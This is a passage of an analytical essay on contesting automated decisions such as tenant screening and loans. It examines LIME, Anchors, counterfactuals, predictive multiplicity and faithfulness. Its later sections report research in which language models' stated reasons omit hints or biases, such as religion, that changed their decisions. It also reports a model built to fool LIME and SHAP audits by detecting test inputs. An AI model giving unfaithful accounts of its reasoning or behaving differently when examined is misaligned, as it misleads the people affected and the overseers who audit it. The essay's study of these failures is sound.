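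Users' privacy is a harder problem. A person who wants to know what a chatbot has told others about him is asking for information from their conversations. In the copyright lawsuit by the *New York Times* and other publishers, a court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and most of the users involved had nothing to do with the dispute. For individual complaints, a company could avoid disclosing conversations by repeatedly asking its own model about the complainant. If a false statement appears once in 200 answers, 1,000 test runs should produce it about five times. The company could then show him the false text without revealing who had asked about him.

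Dependants' rights could also intrude on the decision subject. Suppose the tenant's former husband asks for her screening file, saying that the refusal affects their child. He may be sincere, or he may want her income and address for a custody dispute. It would be safer to let him submit evidence about the child's needs, but not see the file or pursue the case if she doesn't want to.

Free speech is the strongest reason for caution about damages. A company that had to pay for every false sentence might block all answers about named people, including accurate ones that journalists and voters need. The Georgia court's refusal to impose strict liability reflects a similar concern. The Munich court gave Google's free-speech interest little weight because an algorithm had generated the text and it didn't express anyone's conviction. That reasoning is persuasive for Google but less so for users,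 whose interest in receiving answers doesn't depend on who or what writes them.

The burden on users depends heavily on the remedy. An order to stop repeating a particular false statement takes little from users and doesn't require anyone to read their conversations. Large damages without proof of fault would give companies a reason to block far more than the false statement. It therefore makes sense to let anyone an output identifies demand a check and a correction, but to set stricter conditions for compensation. Walters might have got a correction under such a rule if he had asked for one, but he would still have had no claim to money for harm he admitted he hadn't suffered.

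## What explanation methods reveal about a wrong decision

In the EU, the tenant with the namesake's eviction on her record could demand an explanation of the decision. How much the explanation helps her contest it depends on the kind she gets, because even an accurate one can leave out the eviction.

Counterfactual explanations, LIME and Anchors are common methods that work by changing some of a model's inputs, running the model again and recording how the output changes. None of them requires inspecting the model's inner workings, so developers can use the same method on a four-term formula or a neural network.

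### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, describe how software can find a counterfactual explanation, meaning changed inputs that would have led to a different output. The software looks for an altered case x′ that gets the desired output y′ and differs as little as possible from the real case x. To do so, it minimises

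λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model and d is the distance between the two cases. The first term grows as the altered case's output moves further from the desired one, and the software raises λ until the output is close enough. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating the distance by dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies between people (its median absolute deviation) and adding up the results. This tends to produce explanations that change only a few inputs.

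Any of these changes would have got the tenant accepted:

| Change | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income of 3.7 times the rent instead of 3 | 60 | 0.7 ÷ 0.5 = 1.4 |
| 7.5 years in her job instead of 4 | 60 | 3.5 ÷ 2 = 1.75 |
| No eviction record | 78 | Whatever the developer decides |

The distances assume that income typically varies by half the rent and time in a job by two years. The eviction record has no usable distance, because most applicants have no eviction and so the typical variation is zero. If the developer sets the distance at 1, the tenant learns about the eviction record. If the developer sets it at 2, she reads, "Had your income been 3.7 times the rent, you would have been accepted." That sentence is true and easy to understand, but it leaves out the false record, so she has no reason to look for one.

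A search for counterfactuals can also give yes-or-no inputs impossible values, such as 0.72 for whether the tenant has an eviction. Wachter and colleagues tried their method on a model that predicted law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. The data coded race as 0 for white students and 1 for Black students, but the first search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When the search could use only 0 or 1 for race, the counterfactuals changed the race of Black students but not of white students, which was evidence that the model treated Black students differently because of their race.

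An explanation can omit a factor that affected the decision. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged therefore doesn't show that race was irrelevant, nor does the sentence about the tenant's income show that the eviction was.

Wachter and colleagues intended counterfactuals to help people contest decisions. Someone who doesn't know which data mattered might have to check tens of thousands of entries, but if she learns that the bank refused her because of a low income, she can check whether it has her income right. This works if the explanation happens to mention the faulty entry. They recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which would improve the tenant's chances, but a company that chose which ones to send could still leave out the eviction.

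### LIME and Anchors

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", produces a list of inputs with weights. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe these steps:

1. The software makes many altered copies of a case by removing some of its features at random.
2. It runs the model on every copy.
3. It counts each copy more heavily the more closely it resembles the original.
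4. It fits a short linear formula to the model's outputs.
5. It presents the weights in that formula as the explanation.

The software chooses the formula g that minimises the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over all copies z. The closeness weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced the explanation method LIME, gives the example of a model that predicts a patient has flu. The explanation shows the doctor that sneezing and a headache counted in favour of flu and that the absence of fatigue counted against it. LIME can also expose a bad rule. One model distinguished messages about atheism from those about Christianity with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion but appeared almost entirely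 in atheism messages in the training data (99% of the messages containing it).

The tenant's formula is already linear, so LIME would recover it almost exactly. Her list would show +30 for income, −25 for the eviction record and +8 for her job. She would learn that the record counted against her, but only she can know that it is false. A leasing agent who read the same list would see a sensible reason to refuse her. If the company reported only the largest item, she would see her income and not the eviction record.

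LIME is less dependable when the model isn't linear. Wachter and colleagues show that lines fitted around the same point on a curve can slope up or down, depending on the width of the neighbourhood used to fit them. In their example, a person who used one of these lines to aim for a score of −10 would have scored 91.5. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a faithful linear explanation may not exist for some cases, and suggest measuring how well the line fits and reporting the result to the reader.

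Two years later, in *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), the same researchers proposed explaining an output with a rule called an anchor. As long as a case meets the anchor's conditions, changing its other features almost never changes the output. An anchor's *precision* is the share of altered cases meeting its conditions that get the same output, and the paper requires at least 95%. Its *coverage* is the share of all cases to which it applies.

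To build an anchor, the software starts with an empty rule and tries adding each of the person's features in turn. It tests each candidate rule on altered cases, keeps the one with the highest precision, and repeats this until the tests show with statistical confidence that precision has reached 95%. For a model that predicted which loans would go bad, one anchor was a credit score of 649 or less. For a model that predicted rearrest, an anchor included being male, Black and unmarried, which would be relevant to a defence lawyer.

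The tenant's anchor might be "has an eviction record and earns no more than three times the rent". Applicants who meet both conditions can pass only if they have been in their job for at least seven and a half years, and there may be few such people. Almost any anchor for her refusal would have to include the eviction, because an applicant with her income and no eviction scores at least 70. So an anchor would probably help her more than the nearest counterfactual would.

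### What an explanation can prove

Most people who get an explanation have no false record to discover. They may still notice something odd in it, and legal scholars have hoped that such oddities would give people grounds to contest. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*, test this hope mathematically. They judge each decision by the operator's own standard, for example a bank's policy of lending to anyone with more than an 80% chance of repaying. They then distinguish four claims that a refused applicant might try to prove, from the strongest ground for reversal to the weakest:

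| Level | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges the person | She would have repaid |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision isn't the one her true data warrant | People with her true data have a 90% chance of repaying |
| Somewhere contestability | Someone with similar data gets a wrong decision | The bank wrongly lends to a similar applicant |
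| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for someone with similar data | It gives a similar applicant 95% instead of 85% |

The first two claims don't imply each other. A refusal could be justified by a person's data but still be wrong about her, because she might win the lottery and repay the loan. Only these two claims are reasons to reverse the decision about her, because the others could be true even if the bank had judged her correctly.

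The paper's main example uses a standard German credit dataset. A model refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344, but would have accepted a request for 1,382. LIME likewise gave the loan amount a positive weight. Most people would expect a larger loan to be harder to get, so they would suspect a mistake.

Suppose a counterfactual explanation shows a refused loan applicant that a very similar applicant would be approved, and the refused applicant is right that the two should get the same decision. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that one of the decisions must then be wrong, but that this conflict doesn't show which. The mistake may be the other applicant's approval.

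The theorem about LIME is weaker still. Suppose the true chance of repayment rises with income, but LIME gives income a negative weight. A falling line can't match a rising curve better than a flat line, so if the falling line fits the model closely enough, the model must be wrong somewhere nearby. The fit is close enough if its average squared error is smaller than the variance of the product of the weight and the input, and the proof assumes that the inputs vary independently. The model's error may not change anyone's decision.

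A toy example shows both results. Each applicant has a number x between 0 and 1, which is also their true chance of repaying. The bank lends if its model estimates that chance to be above 0.5, but the model is faulty and gives 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise.

- An applicant at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and a refusal, while one at 0.26 gets an estimate of 0.52 and a loan. The refusal is correct and the loan is the mistake.
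- An applicant at 0.6 gets an estimate of 0.8. Around that point the estimate falls as the true chance rises, which is the wrong way round, but everyone within 0.1 of this applicant still gets the right decision.

The result for Anchors is less convincing. In this case, an applicant has a sufficient reason for acceptance, such as large savings, but an anchor shows that the model refuses nearly everyone who shares certain other features with her. The theorem again concludes only that there is an error somewhere near her case. But if the reason is sufficient and applies to her, refusing her was wrong, whatever the anchor shows. The paper's counterexample avoids this objection only because its applicant doesn't meet the conditions of the rule for acceptance. In practice, few such rules hold without exception, so the weaker conclusion is usually safer.

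The German example also shouldn't be taken as typical of real lending. The model that favored the larger loan was right 68% of the time, and since 70% of the people in the data were good borrowers, a bank would have been right more often by lending to everyone. But the theorems don't depend on this example, and operators can fairly cite them in reply to anyone who demands a loan because the model behaves strangely near their case.

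### Wrong inputs and overruling evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues propose replacing explanations with three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision: wrong inputs, overruling evidence and predictive multiplicity.

Suppose a landlord refuses a tenant because of a model's score, and she has evidence that one of the inputs was wrong. If she can prove what the correct data are, and the model would have accepted her with them, then the refusal was wrong by the landlord's own standard. This argument assumes that the model is correct, but the landlord can't deny that without admitting that he had no good reason to rely on the score.

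She needs to see both her file and the score she would get without the error, because not every correction changes the decision. If the file had the right eviction record but showed four years in her job instead of five, correcting the job length would raise her score from 53 to 55, still below the threshold.

*Overruling evidence* consists of true facts that the system never considered and that would have changed its decision. In the paper's example, a student whose professor accuses her of cheating produces handwritten notes and the document's version history. The professor can consider these, but software that sees only the submitted text can't. If the tenant had been the one evicted, but after the building was sold, papers from the case could also be overruling evidence.

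Freiesleben and colleagues base this on the principle that people should judge by all the evidence they have. They also offer a proof that, with the best possible models, considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. This result holds when the operator's threshold is 50%, but it can fail at other thresholds. Suppose a bank requires an 80% chance of repayment and lends to 200 applicants who each seem to have an 85% chance. On average, 30 will default. If the bank had more evidence, showing that half the applicants have a 95% chance and half have 75%, it would refuse the second group, 75 of whom would have repaid. Another 5 people in the first group would default, so the bank would make 80 mistakes instead of 30.

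The bank may still be better off. An 80% threshold makes sense if a default costs four times as much as turning away a good borrower, and at that ratio the total cost falls from 120 to 95. The principle therefore still holds, but more evidence can lead to more wrongful refusals.

Overruling evidence is also hard to assess. The operator has no model that includes the sale of the building, so the tenant has to argue how much the sale should matter, and a person has to consider her argument. She will naturally send only evidence that helps her, so the reviewer should ask questions about it, but shouldn't dismiss it for that reason.

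### When equally good models disagree

Developers make many choices that have no single right answer, such as which past tenants to include in the training data or which random number starts the training. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about one person, which is called *predictive multiplicity*. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) distinguishes this from the broader "Rashomon effect", in which equally good models may make the same predictions but rely on different inputs.

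Freiesleben and colleagues use the disagreement to estimate a minimum chance of error:

estimated bound = the smaller of (share of models that accept, share of models that refuse)

Suppose another applicant's file is entirely correct. The screening company trains 20 equally good models, of which 13 refuse him and 7 accept him. If he should have been accepted, 13 models are wrong about him, and if he should have been refused, 7 are. So at least 35% of the models are wrong about him, even though nobody knows the right decision. This is the estimated bound, the smaller of the two shares (0.65 and 0.35).

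The bound describes how often the company's way of building models would produce one that misjudges him. It doesn't mean that his refusal has a 35% chance of being wrong, because the company used one particular model, which was either right or wrong about him, and the bound doesn't show which. "Right" here means matching what his data warrant, so the bound also doesn't show whether he would have paid the rent.

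The bound also doesn't show whether most of the models refused him. If only 7 of the 20 had refused him and the company happened to use one of those 7, the bound would still be 0.35, but his complaint would be much stronger. He should therefore be told both the share of models that refused him and the share that didn't. With only 20 models, the estimate is also rough, and another 20 could easily give 0.25 or 0.45.

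Agreement between models proves little if the data are wrong. All 20 models might refuse the tenant because each uses the same false eviction record. Her bound would then be zero, even though refusing her was a mistake. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming the inputs are correct.

An operator can influence the figure through its choice of models. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, call the same formula the "conflict ratio". They tested it on artificial data in which the outcomes of half the cases were random, with even odds. When they trained 10,000 models on the same examples, the models agreed far too often about those cases. A set of 200 models, each trained on a different random resample, reflected that randomness much more accurately. A company that wanted its decisions to look certain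 could therefore retrain on identical data. The figure also depends on which models count as "equally good". Frohnapfel and colleagues included models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best one, a generous margin that allows more disagreement.

Estimates of how often models disagree in practice vary widely. *Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty* (2020) cites a finding by Marx and his coauthors that, for COMPAS, a US tool that predicts reoffending, the choice between models of nearly equal accuracy could change 44% of predictions. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) reports much less disagreement among models built from the records of Catalan prisons, which have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. All 78 models agreed on nearly 70% of the people released in 2019, and most of the disputed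 cases lay close to the threshold. This may be partly because the models had to meet extra conditions, such as never raising a prisoner's estimated risk in response to progress in rehabilitation.

Singh and Castillo propose a "built-in appeal" that gives each prisoner the lowest risk any of the models assigns, so nobody has to file anything. Compared with the first models they trained, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as likely to reoffend from 43% to 28%. It also raised the share of reoffenders the models missed from 17% to 31%, although the tool now in use misses 84%.

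Under the same policy, a landlord would accept the applicant whom 7 of 20 models accept. But if the landlord has only one apartment, giving that applicant the benefit of the doubt might mean turning away another. The policy also wouldn't help the tenant whose record is false.

Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that developers could use these figures to meet the AI Act's requirements on reporting accuracy for "specific persons". The Act also mentions groups of persons, so a developer could presumably report group averages instead. Either way, the figures would go to the operator rather than the applicant. It is also unclear how much they matter when a person makes the final decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out that researchers have rarely tested whether disagreement between models carries through to human decisions.

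### Letting people ask "what if"

Huang and Grote also doubt that standard counterfactual explanations do much for contestation, and they describe three kinds of failure.

A person contesting discrimination may need a counterfactual that nobody thinks to generate. An employer's model might reject a Black woman who would still have been rejected as a white woman or a Black man, but not as a white man. Someone would have to test every combination of changes to find this, and there are 7 combinations for three yes-or-no characteristics and 31 for five. An employer that picks which results to disclose can also choose harmless ones, which Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call "explanation hacking".

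A model can also fail to generalise to an unusual person, such as Yaojun, the vegan with the blood disorder. A counterfactual about his diet would help him contest the prediction, but it would give most vegans no grounds to contest theirs. Software can't easily select the useful counterfactual for each person, because that requires knowing where the model goes wrong, and developers who knew that would try to fix the model.

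The last kind of failure is an error in data or computation. Aisha, whose bank had an outdated figure for her debts, would notice the error only if the counterfactual happened to concern that figure. Showing her the bank's records would be quicker, although correct records wouldn't reveal a mistake in how the bank combined them.

Huang and Grote suggest letting people put a limited number of their own "what if" questions to the model, with help from a caseworker. Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale made a similar proposal in 2014 for consumers who wanted to see how changes to their credit history would affect their score. The tenant would need to ask only one question: "What if I had no eviction record?" The answer, 78, would show that the record made the difference.

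She would first need a reason to ask it. Huang and Grote compare people in her position to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows all her own habits but not which of them matter until a doctor asks. A caseworker who had seen other disputes could suggest questions, and a summary of the inputs that usually count most would also help. For the tenant, a copy of her file would be enough.

Freiesleben and colleagues want similar access and argue that the GDPR may already require it as part of the right to an explanation. Their reading goes further than any ruling so far. The EU's Court of Justice has accepted that it may be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result, but it hasn't held that they can choose the data.

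Companies reasonably worry about trade secrets. The tenant already knows her score of 53. If she could ask three questions, what her score would be with a higher income, with a longer time in her job, and with no eviction, she could work out the weights of 10, 2 and 25, then the base of 40, and so have the entire formula. A yes-or-no answer would reveal much less and would still tell her that the correction changes the result. A model with hundreds of inputs is harder to copy, but applicants, or a competitor posing as applicants, could pool their answers, so a cap on questions per person gives only partial protection.

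Gaming is a smaller problem when people are disputing facts. Knowing that an eviction lowers a score by 25 points doesn't help anyone remove a real eviction from their record, and a landlord can check a claimed income against payslips. The risk is greater for inputs that people can change without becoming better tenants, such as keywords in an application. Huang and Grote add that people who are well off would find such changes easiest, so openness could widen inequality. An operator could reduce the risk by answering questions only about facts the person disputes. This would be enough for the tenant but not for Kenji, who needs to ask what would have happened if he were white.

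The risk to privacy depends on the model. Somebody set the formula used in the tenant's case by hand, so her questions can't reveal anything about other tenants. Answers from a model trained on people's records may reveal something about those people, and the techniques for preventing this are effective only if the number of questions is limited. These objections seem strong enough to justify a cap on questions and short answers, but not refusing to answer the tenant's one question.

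### Enough evidence for a review

The theorems about explanations concern what would justify reversing a decision. Huang and Grote's definition of contestability requires only enough evidence to trigger a review, and explanations look much more useful by that standard. If a list shows −25 for an eviction and the tenant says she has never been evicted, that is enough reason to check the court file. Freiesleben and colleagues themselves accept that an error near a person's case can be a starting point.

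The lower standard also suits predictive multiplicity better. A bound of 0.35 is a good reason for a person to read the file but a weak reason to reverse a refusal, since the majority of models may be right.

Not every strange result that an explanation method turns up helps an applicant contest a refusal. Most models make errors somewhere, so if 900 of 1,000 refused applicants could each find a strange result near their own case, those results would do little to show which refusals to review. A strange result is more useful when it points to something specific that a reviewer can check, such as an entry in the file or a rule that rewards people for borrowing more.

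A lower standard doesn't help the tenant either if she receives only the sentence about earning 3.7 times the rent, because that sentence gives her nothing to dispute.

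## Whether an explanation must be faithful to be useful

The explanation the tenant received, about earning 3.7 times the rent, is at least true of the software. A landlord could also send her a false explanation, intentionally or not. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation accurately describes what produced the output, and researchers commonly treat it as a basic requirement. A serious argument against requiring it is that people often contest human decisions without knowing what the decision-maker was thinking.

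### Faithful, plausible, complete and true

An explanation is *plausible* if the reader finds it convincing, and *complete* if it covers everything that affected the output. It can be both and still rely on facts that are false. Suppose the tenant keeps a dog, and the landlord sends her one of these explanations of her score:

| Explanation | Faithful? | Plausible? | Complete? | Facts correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
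| "Your file contains an eviction, which lowered your score." | Yes | Yes | No | No, the eviction is another woman's |
| "You would have passed if you earned 3.7 times the rent." | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "You keep a dog, which lowered your score." | No | Yes | No | Yes, she has a dog |
| The full formula, with her points for each item | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, the eviction is another woman's |

The tenant would probably believe the explanation about her dog, because many landlords refuse dogs. But the formula doesn't include pets, so she would still score 53 if she gave the dog away.

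An explanation can be faithful to a model's inner workings (the steps by which it computes an output) or to its behaviour (how the output changes when the inputs change). Suppose one screening company's program adds up the tenant's points, a competitor's program looks up her combination of facts in a table, and both always return the same score. "Without the eviction you would have scored 78" is faithful to the behaviour of both programs, but "The software subtracted 25 points" describes the inner workings of only the program that adds.

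For most challenges, the program's behaviour matters most. The tenant, for example, wants to know what would happen if the company corrected her file. The inner workings matter more when outsiders can't test the behaviour properly, for instance because the program treats test cases differently from real ones.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that even tests of faithfulness that look only at behaviour can give opposite results. Suppose a landlord's software refuses anyone with an eviction or a criminal record. An applicant has both, and the landlord mentions only the eviction. One common test, *comprehensiveness*, removes the stated reason and checks whether the output changes. The explanation fails this test because the criminal record is still enough for a refusal. Another test, *sufficiency*, keeps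 only the stated reason and checks whether the output stays the same. The explanation passes this test because the eviction alone is enough for a refusal.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither test is correct in general, because "be accurate about the model" leaves open what the explanation claims. The choice should depend on what the explanation is for. Someone contesting this refusal needs to know about both records, so the test that the landlord's explanation fails is more useful to her.

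### Why a false explanation misleads the challenger

The argument for requiring faithfulness is that a challenge succeeds by defeating the grounds for a decision. An unfaithful explanation misstates those grounds, so a person who relies on it disputes the wrong ones. If an explanation wrongly attributes the tenant's score to her dog, she could send the landlord a glowing reference for the dog, and he could believe it, without her score changing.

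US credit law already requires faithful explanations, since lenders must state the factors they actually considered or scored. Shanklin and colleagues trace the rule partly to a wish to deter discrimination. A lender may hesitate to use race if it has to disclose that it did, but not if it can give "length of residence" as the reason instead.

Developers can also build a model that makes standard explanation methods produce false results. LIME and SHAP, which divides responsibility for a score among the inputs, both run a model on altered copies of a person's data. Many of these copies look unlike any real person. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, trained a program to recognise such copies and used it inside a model that predicted reoffending, based on the records of 6,172 defendants in Florida. The model rated Black defendants high-risk and everyone else low-risk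 when it received their real data, but used an invented feature unrelated to race when it received an altered copy.

LIME ranked the invented feature first for every defendant in the test set, although race alone still determined the model's decisions about real people. SHAP was harder to fool, but the trick displaced race as the most important factor for 84% of defendants. Someone who received one of these explanations would have had no reason to suspect discrimination.

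For the trick to work, an operator would need to know which method an examiner was going to use, because models designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. Even then, a simple table of decisions by race would have exposed the model.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) points out that a bank and the customer it refuses have opposing interests, and that the bank usually decides how to explain the refusal. It can choose the explanation method, the method's settings, the model and sometimes the group of people the method compares the customer with. Many different choices are defensible, and they lead to different explanations. In a standard German credit dataset, the researchers found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. In a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP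 explained their predictions differently even for a patient on whom they agreed.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model generally has no unique true reason for a decision. They advise examiners who can run a model to ignore the company's explanations and test the model directly. This is good advice for a regulator, but the tenant can't run the model, and the explanation may be all she has. Faithfulness still matters even though her refusal may have many defensible explanations, because some questions, such as whether she would have passed without the eviction, have only one answer.

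An operator engages in "explanation hacking" when it discloses only the true explanations that suit it. To prevent this, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue in *Explanation Hacking* (2024), explanations should aim to help people understand a decision instead of just telling them what to change. Huang and Grote reply that understanding the main reason may not be enough. Kenji, a rejected job applicant, has grounds to object if the employer would have accepted an otherwise identical white applicant, even if he was rejected mainly for lack of experience.

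### Reasons that bind the person who gives them

People's explanations are often unfaithful too. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study that asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when they explained their choice. Zerilli and colleagues' loan officer, who doesn't realise that an applicant's clothes swayed her, makes a similar mistake.

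An appeal against a human decision can succeed without anyone finding out what the official was really thinking, because institutions treat a stated reason as a commitment. Courts do this when they refuse to let an agency substitute a new reason. If a challenge had to address the real causes of a decision, such appeals would often be hopeless. Bordt and colleagues cite the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who holds that data protection law requires "the justification of such decision-making rather than an explanation" of its mechanics.

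Suppose the landlord tells the tenant that her income is too low, although her score was low because of the eviction. His published rule requires an income of 2.5 times the rent, and she sends payslips showing that she earns three times the rent. If the law holds him to the reason he gave, she wins, even though it misstated why the software scored her low. An operator that gives unfaithful reasons therefore risks having to defend a weaker ground than the real one.

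Winning this way would leave the eviction in her file, so the next landlord would probably refuse her. She would also lose if the stated reason were true. If the landlord's rule required an income of 3.5 times the rent, he could cite her income and stand by the refusal, even if he had accepted a dozen tenants who earned less. She could show the inconsistency only by comparing her case with theirs. Stated reasons can adequately replace faithful ones only if they bind the operator in every similar case and someone checks that they do. At present, the law mostly holds only public bodies to the reasons they give.

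### Which challenges need a faithful explanation

How much faithfulness matters depends on what the person is trying to show.

If the data are wrong, the tenant can ignore the landlord's explanation once she has her file and her corrected score, even if he blamed the dog. If he sends her only a short letter, the letter has to be faithful about the eviction, or she won't know to look for it. A binding but unfaithful reason would help her only by luck, as the one about her income did.

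Faithfulness matters most when the problem is hidden discrimination. An operator that discriminates can often find a respectable reason that is true of the applicant, so holding it to that reason doesn't help. The applicant needs a faithful answer to a specific question, such as whether he would have got an interview if he were white. The operator has a motive to avoid that question, so it is better for someone independent to test the model, using data realistic enough that a model like Slack and colleagues' can't distinguish it from real applications. Records of how the operator treated other applicants may also reveal a pattern of discrimination, even without an explanation.

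People can sometimes contest a decision without a faithful explanation because the outcome itself breaks a rule. Suppose the law entitles everyone who earns less than $1,500 a month to a housing benefit, and an agency's software refuses a man who earns $1,200. He is entitled to the money whether the software misread his income, counted his brother's or made some other mistake, so he needs only the rule and his payslips to contest the refusal. Other rules forbid a particular reason for a decision, as when a state prohibits landlords from considering sealed eviction cases. A landlord may still refuse an applicant for other reasons, so the applicant needs a faithful explanation to show that the sealed case counted against her.

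A faithful explanation covers only what the system counted, so it doesn't show which facts the developers left out. If the eviction were the tenant's own but had followed the sale of the building, she would need a list of the inputs to see that the system didn't consider why a tenant was evicted. A justification might then help her more than a faithful explanation. She can say little in reply to "An eviction lowers the score by 25 points." If the landlord writes that people with evictions tend to stop paying rent, she can reply that she never missed a payment, even if he thought of this reason only while writing the letter.

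Some people can therefore contest a decision without a faithful explanation. Requiring one in general still makes sense, because someone who has been refused seldom knows in advance which of these grounds she has.

### Language models that explain themselves

Unlike the tenant's formula, a language model can produce a decision and a fluent explanation of it in the same reply. The model generates the explanation as it generates any other text, and the explanation may not match what influenced the decision, even if it reads like a record of how the decision was reached.

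In a discouraging early study from 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, but their written reasoning did not mention the pattern.

Newer *reasoning models* write out a long thinking trace before they answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether these traces were more faithful by adding hints to questions, such as a note suggesting an answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

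Some later models acknowledge hints much more often, but almost entirely in their thinking traces. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, acknowledged hints in 93% of its thinking traces and in none of its final answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 97.8% and 5.3%. An applicant would normally receive the answer without the trace, and so would see almost none of these acknowledgments. The rates depend on how researchers measure them. Two automatic methods in the same study gave overall faithfulness rates of 69.7% and 82.6%, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a finding that the choice of method can shift the result by up to 30 percentage points.

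*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a real loan refusal than tests that use hints in quiz questions. Seven models, mostly from 2025, assessed pairs of loan applications, university applications and CVs that differed in one respect. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application gave the applicant a minority religion. When the decision changed, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. In one pair, it called the same debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem in the refusal and a minor one in the approval. The refused applicant could have checked the ratio, found it correct and decided not to contest the refusal.

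The stated reasons can also be biased even when the decisions look fair. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 8,373 real mortgage applications, each in two versions that differed only in details of the neighbourhood, including its share of minority residents. One model, Mistral-7B, refused the two versions at nearly the same rate, but when it refused both, it gave significantly more reasons for the version from the minority neighbourhood in 12 of the 15 comparisons. The differences were small. In another model, the largest was 2.46 reasons against 2.27. But each extra reason gives the applicant one more thing to disprove. Telling the models to avoid bias did not reliably help, and it widened the gap in how often they gave the reason "Other", which is almost impossible to contest.

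A model's stated reason may still have some connection to its choice. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models trivia questions and gave them a short profile of each possible answer. If a model said it rejected an option because the profile lacked, say, a date of death, Rastogi added one and asked again. In one group of models, adding the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length. A second group showed no clear effect. In a pilot, about 32% of the specific complaints were plainly wrong, because the profile already contained the fact the model called missing. A person who was refused could easily contest that kind of mistake if she could see the file.

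Larger models seem to explain their decisions more faithfully. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own decision would change, then checked whether it did. The percentage of edits that worked rose by 12 points with each doubling of model size. The strongest current models may therefore explain themselves more faithfully than most of the models in these experiments. But *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) warns that as models improve, their explanations can become more plausible without becoming more faithful, which would make the remaining errors harder to notice.

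### When a model drafts the refusal

Suppose the landlord pastes the tenant's file and her score of 53 into a chatbot and asks for a polite refusal. The chatbot did not compute the score and doesn't have the formula, so it can only guess at the reasons, and it may well write a convincing paragraph about her income. To prevent this, the screening company's software should work out the main factors from the formula, and the chatbot should only put them into words. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) also recommends building explanations of eligibility decisions from the rules that produced them.

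A refusal is harder to explain when the language model makes the decision itself. If the landlord asks the model for its reasons afterwards, it generates new text, which *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) considers unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. If he asks for reasons along with the decision, the request may influence the decision.

The landlord can at least test a draft letter before sending it, by removing the fact it cites from the tenant's file and running the model again several times. If the model refuses her in 18 of 20 runs with the eviction in her file and in 3 of 20 without it, the eviction clearly mattered. If it still refuses her in 17 of 20 runs without the eviction, either the draft is misleading or something else in the file was enough for a refusal on its own, in which case the letter should mention that too. Changing the name or neighbourhood can also reveal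 influences that are unlikely to appear in the model's explanation.

An operator should also keep the thinking trace, so that a reviewer or regulator can look for admissions that are missing from the letter. The experiments with hints show that a trace without admissions proves little. Someone at the company needs to adopt the stated reasons as the company's own and accept that the refusal is invalid if they are wrong. Otherwise the company could dismiss a false reason as the model's mistake and ask the model for a better one. The bar on after-the-fact reasons is meant to prevent this in public agencies.

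### Faithful explanations that do not help

A faithful explanation, like the tenant's sentence about earning 3.7 times the rent, can pass all these checks and still be useless to the person who receives it.

An explanation can also give a real ground for refusal but omit another that would have been enough on its own. In one of Arunkumar V's examples, a family applying for public housing in the US has assets over the limit and owns a suitable home. Either fact is enough for a refusal, but the model Gemma-4-12B mentioned only the assets. If the family reduced their assets and applied again, the agency would refuse them because of the home. The omission would hurt them just as much if they wanted to contest the decision. If the home actually belonged to someone else with the same name, the family would not know to dispute the record.

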